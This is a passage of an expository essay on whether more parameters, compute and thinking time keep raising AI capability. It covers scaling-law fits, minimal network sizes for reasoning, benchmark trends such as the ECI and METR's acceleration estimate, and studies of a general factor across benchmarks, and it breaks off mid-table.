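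The same formula can give very different forecasts with different constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for alternative constants that fitted four published sets of experiments at least as well as the standard method's choice. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The curves disagreed about the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a clear dip in the loss at all nine budgets they tried, so we can be confident that each budget has a best size. But it is much harder to say what that size is for the largest models.

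The best size also depends on what the budget has to cover. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects its model to answer billions of questions also has to pay to run it, so it may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text. The size of a commercial model is therefore weak evidence of the size at which a model would be most intelligent.

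### The smallest network that can reason

In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning more directly than text prediction does, by training networks from scratch on knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a collection of simple facts, each linking two things, such as "Washington is the capital of the USA". If a network learns that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Cora's father, it could infer that Ann is Cora's grandmother, even if that fact was not in its training data.

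The networks trained only on the facts, then answered 1,000 questions about missing facts that they could infer. Each question had ten options, and the network had to choose without writing out any steps. The first graph came from Freebase, a database released by Google, and contained 310,116 facts about 14,505 people, places and other things. Larger networks learned the training facts better, as usual. But after long training, the error on the missing facts fell as the networks got bigger, then rose again. This pattern was clearest when the researchers replaced every name with a random number, so that the networks couldn't use the names as clues.

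The larger networks can match the best result if training stops early enough, so this apparent peak is weaker support than it seems for the idea that limited room forces a mind to find rules. Larger networks get worse later in training because they overfit, meaning they adapt so closely to their training facts that they handle new ones badly. Wang and colleagues therefore judge each network by its best result at any point in training, and define the optimal size as the smallest that comes close to the lowest error any network can reach. Under this definition, a network above the optimal size is larger than necessary but doesn't perform worse.

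The networks are likely to overfit here because they train on the same facts repeatedly. At 1,024 facts per step, 10,000 steps on the Freebase graph would show each fact about 33 times. Hoffmann and colleagues' models were far less likely to overfit because they had more text than they could get through. The U-shape is therefore mainly a warning for developers who run short of new data and reuse what they have.

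To find out what determines the smallest sufficient size, Wang and colleagues generated artificial graphs and changed one feature at a time. More facts, more kinds of link and more things to link all called for a bigger network, while the number of logical rules made little difference. They combined these effects in a measure called graph search entropy:

H = n (log λ + R)

Here n is the number of nodes in the graph, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes are linked. In a random walk that is as unpredictable as the links allow, log λ is the average uncertainty about where the next step leads, and R is the uncertainty about which kind of link it follows. If every node links to eight others, λ is 8 and log λ is three bits. If half of those links are of one kind and half of another, R adds one bit. That makes four bits per node, so a graph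 of 250,000 nodes has an entropy of a million bits.

Each extra bit required about 124 more parameters, so a network could reason over about 0.008 bits per parameter. At that rate, a graph with a million bits would need a network of about 125 million parameters. A straight line accounted for 85% of the variation in the smallest sufficient size. The Freebase graph fell close to this line, even though the researchers had fitted it only to artificial graphs.

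Memorising takes far fewer parameters. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks on controlled sets of facts and found that the networks could store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing a million bits would take half a million parameters. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated the capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter with random data, which would reduce the requirement to about 280,000 parameters.

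Wang and colleagues warn that the two kinds of bits are different, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning about something takes 250 times as much room as remembering it. Graph search entropy measures how hard the facts are to navigate, while Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much there was to store. The random numbers probably also made the task harder, because in ordinary text a network can treat similar things alike. And the networks had to answer at once, while a model that could write down intermediate steps might need fewer parameters.

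The experiment shows that a network must reach a minimum size to make some inferences, and that this minimum rises with the complexity of the material. It doesn't identify a single size at which reasoning in general begins, because a bigger graph always needs a bigger network.

### A possible peak in analogy

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks more like a real peak. The researchers invented two groups of ten things with the same pattern of relationships, so that each thing in one group matched a thing in the other, as the sun matches an atom's nucleus and the planets match its electrons. They trained a small network on the relationships within each group and most of the matches between the groups, then tested whether it could work out a match it hadn't seen.

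One experiment varied the network's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Networks of width 64 almost never succeeded, and those of width 128 and 256 were more likely to, but at 512 the task again became harder to learn. On a different task, in which the network had to chain two facts together, wider networks did steadily better.

The widest networks may have done badly only because all the widths used the same learning rate. Networks with more layers also did badly at first, but they recovered when Minegishi and colleagues tried other learning rates. Learning to draw analogies also depended on weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. A moderate amount sped up learning, and a high amount prevented it. In one case a network learned to draw analogies and then lost the ability as training continued.

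The test was also tiny. The standard set-up holds back one of ten matches to test each network, and the researchers averaged three runs. They also found that two much larger models, Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, could pick up the same kind of analogy from a prompt. The drop at width 512 is therefore better evidence about training settings than about a limit on size.

### Shrinking gains within one family of models

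Models that companies release in several sizes allow a rougher comparison. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on newly generated problems, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The easy problems include arithmetic and sorting, the medium ones involve number sequences, and the hard ones include sudoku and other logic puzzles. The table gives the scores for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

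| Parameters | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.2% | 19.9% | 14.5% | 28.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 70.6% | 42.3% | 24.4% | 45.8% |
| 4 billion | 82.2% | 59.5% | 34.3% | 58.6% |
| 8 billion | 82.4% | 60.2% | 36.8% | 59.8% |
| 14 billion | 86.8% | 69.5% | 42.5% | 66.3% |
| 32 billion | 84.4% | 76.4% | 43.4% | 68.1% |

Going from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters adds 17.5 points to the average, but going from 14 to 32 billion adds only 1.8. The slowdown also appears in log-odds, so it doesn't come from using percentages. Srivastava and colleagues interpret it as saturation.

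Between 14 and 32 billion parameters, the score on medium problems rose by about 7 points while the score on easy ones fell by more than 2, a difference the average doesn't show. The larger model answered easy problems in the requested format only 93% of the time, compared with 99% for the smaller one, which could explain the whole fall. Scores in the older Qwen2.5 family didn't level off, rising by about 5 points with each doubling from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Models within a family also differ in more than size. For example, developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which narrows the gap between them.

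Differences in training can outweigh size. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters beat the Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion, 58.6% to 53.4%. The smaller model also wrote about ten times as many tokens per answer, so part of its advantage came from thinking time.

The number of parameters seems to matter more than the precision of each one. Rounding the parameters coarsely enough to fit a model in a quarter of the space typically lowered scores by 1 to 3 points. Going from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 8-billion one, which saves as much space, lowered scores by more than 8 points.

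### Whether knowledge needs more room than reasoning

A network that has learned how to add can work out sums without storing them, but it has to store telephone numbers because no rule generates them. We might therefore expect knowledge to depend more on model size than reasoning does.

Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested this by finding the best model size for each skill separately at nine fixed compute budgets, using models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. For a given budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for computer code, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

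The difference might have come from the training text, of which 58% was rich in facts and only 20% was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied these shares at the smallest compute budget. More code raised the best model size for code, and more factual text raised it for knowledge. But when each skill had the same share of relevant text, knowledge still needed a larger model. Code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, since programmers must also remember many facts about their tools.

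This need not contradict the knowledge-graph experiments, in which reasoning took up far more room than memory. Wang and colleagues made their networks reason about thousands of separate facts without writing anything down, while much everyday reasoning applies a few general methods to whatever is in the question. A model can have enough room for those methods but not for all the facts in an encyclopedia.

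Knowledge also seems to benefit less from the improvements in training that have made small models better at other things. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known to very obscure, and tried to exclude any that a model could answer by reasoning. Across 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Each tenfold increase in size added roughly the same number of points.

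Newer models knew hardly any more than older ones of the same size. According to an estimate that Li calls the "Densing Law", capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If that applied to facts, scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Li measured a rise of only 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Even the year someone founded a museum takes about nine bits to store if there are 500 plausible years, or four to five parameters at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate.

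Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted these models' knowledge better than the number used per token. We would expect this if size matters for knowledge mainly because larger models can store more.

But Li's method can't rule out that knowledge peaks at some model size. To remove ambiguous questions, it discards any that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which makes scores more likely to rise with size. The link between size and knowledge is also loose for individual models, and estimates of size from knowledge can easily be off by a factor of two or three.

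### How far thinking time can replace size

The computation needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens the model writes. A small model can therefore write much more than a large one with the same amount of computation. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, averaged 49.8%, and Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion, averaged 49.5%. The small model wrote about 7,000 tokens per answer and the large one about 640, so the small model used about 60% as much computation. A version of the small model without special training in reasoning wrote about 900 tokens per answer and averaged 31.8%.

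Small models can make up for their size only to a limited extent. The smallest Qwen3 model wrote about 7,900 tokens per answer, compared with 4,600 for the largest, but its average score was only 28%, against 68%. Phi-4-mini-reasoning solved only about a quarter of the hard problems. Specialised training can also add little on hard problems. A mathematics version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 27.6% overall, against 19.6% for the general version, but the two scored 3.5% and 3.2% on hard problems.

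Small reasoning models also can't deduce facts they have never stored, such as when an obscure museum opened, however long they think. At 2 bits per parameter, Phi-4-mini-reasoning could hold at most about 7.6 billion bits of facts, compared with 140 billion for Llama 3.3. A small model could look up missing facts if it had access to a search engine.

Srivastava and colleagues also varied how much each model could think, from none to the maximum. On hard problems, extra thinking improved weak models' results by 24% to 44%, but improved those of o3, a strong OpenAI model of 2025, by less than 4%. The benefit of extra thinking therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, and the point where it stops helping one model may not be the same for another.

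### Whether too much thinking lowers accuracy

Thinking longer could also make a model worse. Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning both have 14 billion parameters, but Phi-4-reasoning writes far more before it answers.

| Problems | Phi-4 | Phi-4-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.9% with 379 tokens | 72.2% with 6,066 tokens |
| Medium | 38.2% with 687 tokens | 61.4% with 8,792 tokens |
| Hard | 28.2% with 1,033 tokens | 36.2% with 6,688 tokens |

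The longer answers went with better results on medium and hard problems, but worse results on easy ones. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that each round of checking has a chance c of correcting a wrong answer and a chance s of spoiling a right one. If a model is right with probability p before the check, its probability of being right afterwards is:

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

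Repeated checks move this probability towards c / (c + s), which is 67% if c is 20% and s is 10%. At these rates, one check lowers accuracy from 80% to 76% on easy problems and raises it from 30% to 41% on hard ones.

In this calculation, accuracy on the same problems moves steadily towards one level and never rises and then falls. It would peak only if s grew as the reasoning got longer, which is plausible, perhaps because the model would have more of its own earlier mistakes to build on. Srivastava and colleagues report that reasoning models introduced errors in 87.6% of their attempts to correct themselves. But in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, the same models didn't fail until move 89 of 127, whereas ordinary models failed at move 23.

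Comparing the two Phi models doesn't isolate the effect of answer length, because their training also differed. Comparing long and short answers from a single model can mislead too. Models tend to write most on the problems that are hardest for them, so their longest answers would often be wrong even if every extra token helped. A fair test has to give one model the same problems several times and change only how long it may think. The best thinking time would probably differ from problem to problem, as it does for people.

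### When models stop trying harder

*Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) measured how many tokens models use to reason as a problem grows. It used Tents, a logic puzzle in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid. A simple method solves the puzzle in time proportional to the number of squares, so a model using that method would need about twice as many tokens for a grid with twice as many squares.

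OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 roughly followed this pattern on the puzzles they solved. But o3-mini's effort peaked at about 100 squares and declined on larger grids. The three other models tested did not show this decline, and none of the four solved a puzzle with more than 100 squares.

This peak is in how much o3-mini thinks as problems get harder, so it doesn't show that thinking more makes o3-mini less accurate. If anything, thinking more seems to help, since o3-mini could solve larger grids at its highest effort setting, up to 10 by 10, than at lower settings. But it also spent more tokens on small puzzles that it could already solve.

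Critics have replied that many apparent failures of reasoning come from limits on how much a model can write. Srivastava and colleagues discuss one such reply, in which Opus and Lawsen also blame unclear instructions. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a puzzle with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, and writing down each move takes about 12 tokens. Eight disks need about 3,000 tokens and twelve need about 49,000, so a model that can write only 32,000 would fail with twelve disks even if its method were correct.

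Token limits can't be the whole explanation. Srivastava and colleagues left out problems whose solutions wouldn't fit, and most of the freely downloadable models still failed completely with six or more disks, even though the six-disk solution takes only about 760 tokens. A token limit doesn't easily explain o3-mini's decline on the Tents puzzle either. A model that hit a limit should keep writing up to that limit as the puzzles grew, but o3-mini wrote less.

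The way OpenAI trained o3-mini seems a more likely cause, especially since the other models didn't behave the same way. Rewarding short answers, or rarely training on very long problems, could easily teach a model to stop early. o3-mini also dates from early 2025. The unreleased OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 presumably sustained a much longer chain of reasoning than a Tents puzzle requires, so the point where o3-mini stopped was probably not a lasting limit for AI models.

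## Whether AI progress has slowed near the human level

If extra resources stop improving general intelligence near the human range, the best AI models should improve until they reach that range and then stall. Companies have kept adding resources. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade.

### What a ceiling at human level would predict

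A general plateau would affect any kind of machine, while the imitation ceiling is a narrower hypothesis about models that learn from human writing. A model that perfectly predicted what a person would write next would write just as people do, including their mistakes. Training it to predict human writing would therefore not make it cleverer than the people it learned from.

But predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. A crossword setter starts with the answer and invents a clue, while a model that predicts the solutions page has to work out the answer from the clue. A model can also do better than the people who wrote its training text by leaving out their mistakes. Suppose that on each question, 60% of writers give the right answer and the rest are split among several wrong ones. A model that answers in the same proportions is right 60% of the time, but one that always picks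 the most common answer is right every time. This doesn't work when most people make the same mistake.

A ceiling near the human level is least convincing for models that companies also train by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. If a computer can check the answers, the training can reward correct ones even if no person could have found them. The ceiling is more plausible when only people can judge the work, because they may fail to reward anything better than they can recognise.

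If scores levelled off near those of the best people while resources kept growing, that would support both hypotheses, provided the tests left room for higher scores. Some tests don't, because a model loses marks when it correctly disagrees with the experts who wrote the answer key. The strongest evidence against a ceiling would be models that beat the best people on new problems or solve problems nobody has solved before.

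### The frontier since 2024

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train them. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) has since risen by about 14 points a year. Among non-reasoning models, the highest score rose more slowly, by about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The imitation ceiling predicts that it would have stalled instead.

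| Record holder | Released | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The record rose by nearly 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and at almost exactly the same rate from GPT-5 to Fable 5. Fable 5 still held the record when Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September 2026. The twelve weeks without a new record are shorter than the gap of about fifteen weeks between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they don't suggest much of a stall. If the trend has continued, a record-setting model in early December should score about 169, with a 90% range of 165 to 175.

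The straight line is weak evidence that intelligence itself is growing steadily, because the size of an ECI point depends on modelling assumptions. The order of the models alone counts against a plateau, though Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks.

The speed-up in AI progress is less certain than the rise in capabilities. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI had earlier dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI looked at four measures of capability and found no speed-up in one of them.

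### Comparing models with people

A single scale can't easily include both people and machines. Most people score almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. In August 2026, researchers therefore fitted a version of the index with four skills instead of one, and added nine groups of people, ranging from the average person to committees of experts. The expected score on a benchmark is:

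score = g + (1 − g) σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

θ₁ to θ₄ are the test-taker's four abilities, and a₁ to a₄ are how much each one counts on that benchmark. d is the benchmark's difficulty, and g is the score from pure guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. As in the ordinary ECI, σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. A strong ability can make up for a weak one because the formula adds them.

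| Skill | Typical tests | Best models in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract and visual puzzles | Probably above the average person, but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Science questions, hard mathematics | Probably above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | Reading and general knowledge | Unknown, because the main tests lack results for recent models |

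Science test scores overstate how well models compare with human scientists. On one set of graduate-level questions, experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. But every model since 2023 ranks above the human groups on this skill, and the 2023 models were clearly not better scientists than the experts. The tests mostly reward remembering facts from a whole field, while each expert knows one part of it well.

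The other rows are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks. Their first attempts produced different sets of skills each time. To get a stable answer, they had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. The second assumption biases the fit towards continued progress, so it isn't independent evidence against a plateau. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the best models were still below the average person in fluid intelligence, but close to passing every human group on long tasks.

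If the trends continued, models would match experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028. This forecast may already be too slow. Soon after the researchers finished, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The fit didn't use ARC-AGI-3 to define fluid intelligence, but it did use earlier versions of the test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

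### Problems that nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics avoid the difficulty of measuring human ability, because the best mathematicians have already tried and failed to solve them. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was perhaps the most famous until AI proved it in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a proof made with Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

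Genewein and colleagues list another Lean proof from 2026, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how often a computer has to read its input to solve a problem. The conjecture implies that on most inputs an ordinary computer can nearly match a quantum one without reading the input vastly more often. Very large quantum speed-ups of this kind therefore require inputs with some special structure.

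These results and the Navier–Stokes proof, which Genewein and colleagues also list, show that there is no general ceiling at human level for problems whose answers can be checked. They also rule out the strong form of the imitation ceiling, because the models had no human proofs of these statements to imitate.

It is less clear whether the models think better than mathematicians or just think more. Ernest Davis's example of the sped-up mediocre physicist suggests that more thinking isn't enough. Many of the best mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis over 167 years, so a few more lifetimes of similar effort would probably not have solved it. But an AI system can try a huge number of approaches and keep track of them all, which no group of people could do. This ability might matter more than the quality of each idea.

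Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a proof checker can provide endless reliable feedback. Nothing similar exists for a business strategy or a history book. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Most of the reactions he collected were negative, and Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI still had work to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

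These are impressions of one model, but they fit the idea that progress is faster where success is easy to check. They don't show that intelligence has reached a plateau in other areas. OpenAI may have trained the model on the wrong rewards, and better ones might fix the problem without a bigger network. There could still be a ceiling near human level for work that only people can judge. It would be difficult to detect, because they would have to recognise work better than their own.

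### Whether progress is speeding up

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and saw results from unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

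METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR included the newest internal models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

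Catching up with rivals may also explain part of Anthropic's speed-up. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Fable 5. Over that second period, it went from three points behind GPT-5 to slightly ahead of every rival, while the record across all companies kept rising at roughly its old rate.

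Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes two caveats from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't weigh it. Whether progress was "twice as fast" also depends on the ECI's units.

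Even the lowest of these estimates would not be a slowdown. METR found no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in that conclusion. Progress could still plateau later. Growth along an S-shaped curve speeds up until the halfway point, so we can't infer from rapid progress now how far away the top is. Any of the ceilings Ord describes could lie well above the level of the best human mathematicians and still stop progress within a few years.

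### Why the trend can't isolate the effect of size

Companies change model size, training data, training method and thinking time together, and the ECI trend reflects all of these. Some pairs of models in Epoch AI's data give a rough idea of how much each can matter.

| Main difference | Models | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| About nine times as many parameters | LLaMA 7B and 65B, both February 2023 | 96 and 110 |
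| Newer data and training, similar size | LLaMA 7B, February 2023, and Llama 3 8B, April 2024 | 96 and 116 |
| More thinking, same size | Qwen3 235B Instruct and Thinking, both July 2025 | 139 and 145 |

Fourteen months of better data and training added more points than a ninefold increase in size. These comparisons are imperfect because the two Qwen3 models also differed in their training, and the scores of the oldest models could be wrong by nine or ten points. Still, the comparisons show that the trend could have risen a long way without any increase in size.

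We can't find the effect of training compute by dividing the yearly gain by the yearly growth in compute either. If compute grows fourfold a year and accounts for the whole 14-point gain, a tenfold increase is worth 14 / log₁₀ 4, or about 23 points. But Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result each year, to between a third and a sixth of the previous year's level. If we count that as extra compute, a tenfold increase is worth only 10 to 13 points. This still leaves out any separate contribution from thinking time.

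The speed-up at Anthropic is no better a test of whether larger networks help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, and thinks most of it came from researchers' use of AI. The trend could therefore keep rising even if larger networks had stopped helping. It could also flatten because companies ran out of data or good ideas, even if larger networks would still do better.

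Size may explain why Anthropic's Mythos Preview model scored well above the company's earlier trend in spring 2026. A reader commenting on *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that the next model, Opus 4.7, returned to that trend. The reader assumed that Mythos has ten trillion parameters and Opus has two trillion, but these figures are guesses. Even if they are right, any difference in training might also explain the jump.

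## Whether the abilities of AI models rise together

The ECI gives each model a single score, which makes sense only if models that are better at one thing are usually better at others too. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other, a positive manifold. Spearman found it in people, and it is even stronger in AI models, but researchers disagree about how strong it is and whether it is weakening.

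### How to find a general factor

The usual method is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the models' scores that best captures how the models differ. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Maths | Coding | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| E | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Maths has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the other tests, and coding and history have a correlation of 0.8, so this is a positive manifold. The analysis first subtracts each test's average and divides by its standard deviation, which puts the tests on an equal footing. If the results are z₁, z₂ and z₃, it then looks for the weights that make this total vary as much as possible from model to model:

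w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃, where w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1

Without the second condition, bigger weights would always make the total vary more. The best weights here are 0.59 for maths and 0.57 for each of the others, so the total is nearly a plain average. This first principal component accounts for 91% of the variation in the table. The second, which has to be unrelated to the first, accounts for another 7%. It is the difference between coding and history, since A and D are better at coding while B and C are better at history.

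When k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is:

share = r + (1 − r) / k

Even if k tests are unrelated, the first component accounts for 1/k of the variance in scores, or 20% for five tests, and chance raises this share when there are only a few models. To allow for this, researchers run the same analysis on random or shuffled scores and keep only components larger than chance would produce.

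### How strong the general factor is

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took test scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. They discarded 85% of the models as too similar to others, leaving 591. The average correlation between 12 tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40–50% in people.

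Better measurement explains part of this difference. Luck weakens correlations, but it had little effect on these scores because half the tests had 300 questions or more and models don't get tired. On the six shortest tests the average correlation was only 0.63, still higher than in people. The tests were also fairly similar. Nine of the 12 came from one collection of exam questions, MMLU, and none required spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac therefore avoid calling their factor general intelligence, and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or just what the models had learned.

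More recent studies have found even larger shares. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard from July 2026 that included tests of paid professional work. Both studies took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so they aren't fully independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, reports the highest share, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one of the lowest.

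| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12, mostly exam questions | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 standard benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting each thinking setting separately | 12, including professional work | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Wide range, all created since 2023 | About half |

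Larger models tend to score higher on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between these scores and the number of parameters. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly between 10 and 80 billion. This is weak evidence of a plateau, because Ilić and Gignac plotted parameter count on a linear scale. On that scale, the curve would flatten this way even if every tenfold increase in size raised scores by the same amount.

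They also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, which stopped rising at about 15 to 20 billion parameters. This factor measures only the knowledge that a model's general score doesn't predict, so the plateau is consistent with Li's finding that knowledge keeps growing with size.

### Why the percentages differ

How closely abilities appear to rise together depends on which benchmarks are used. Five tests of maths, code and science have more in common than a broader set such as Epoch AI's, which also includes video, computer games and office work. Companies also choose which abilities to test. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that some human abilities are scarce both in the training data and in the benchmarks that the leading developers use, so models' weaknesses in those abilities often go unnoticed. If so, a general factor based on popular benchmarks makes a model's abilities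 look more even than they are.

Benchmarks in different subjects seem to rank AI models almost as similarly as benchmarks in the same subject do. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories, such as coding and maths.

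The median correlation across all pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. If every pair correlated that strongly, the first component would explain about 75% of the variance, but in Epoch AI's principal component analysis it explained only about half. One likely reason is that the correlations cover only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with every other benchmark in the set, while the component analysis covers many more benchmarks.

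Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores to get that wider coverage. It estimated each one from the five most similar models, but such an estimate can't show that a model is unusually good or bad at a test it never took. Zhu and Krakauer avoided estimates by using only models with complete scores, but testers run the full set mainly on well-known models. Zhu started with 548 models and settings and could use only 96.

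The range of quality has a large effect too. Suppose each test score is the sum of a model's overall ability and an unrelated knack for that test. The correlation between two tests is then:

r = G / (G + S)

The correlation between two tests is G / (G + S), where G is the variance in overall ability between models and S is the variance in skill specific to each test. If G is 9 and S is 1, the correlation is 0.9. Among close rivals, G might be only 1, and the correlation between the same tests would drop to 0.5. A study that includes both GPT-2 and the latest models will therefore find a stronger general factor than one that compares only this autumn's releases.

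The models in most of these studies also came out over several years, so two unrelated skills would correlate across them if companies improved both every year. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among children for the same reason, since both increase with age. Krakauer corrected for release date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After the correction, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten pairs of benchmarks were still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71.

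Zhu made a similar correction using a slightly different measure, the share of the variation that the tests have in common. The general factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% range for the change runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so its direction is uncertain. Kearns corrected for model size instead, using 19 sets of language puzzles, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size and date explain some of the positive correlation between tests, but models that are unusually good at one test for their size or date still tend to be good at others.

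Whether to make these corrections depends on the question. The time trend doesn't matter to someone choosing between two models released in the same month. But if we want to know whether progress has raised many abilities at once, removing the trend discards part of what we want to measure.

The percentages can also change with the measuring scale. Kearns first found a single factor with 72% of the shared variation. After he converted the scores to log-odds, he found two large factors, with 41% and 37%. In Zhu's data, the same conversion instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The conversion did not change the order of the models on any test in either dataset. We can therefore be much more confident that the correlations are positive than that the general factor's share is 66%, 75% or 90%.

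### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor was strongest in 2023 and early 2024, when every leading company was training larger models in much the same way, and that it has weakened since. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and divided the models into four periods. The table gives the first component's share on four benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval (coding), GSM8K (school maths word problems) and MATH (competition maths problems).

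| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
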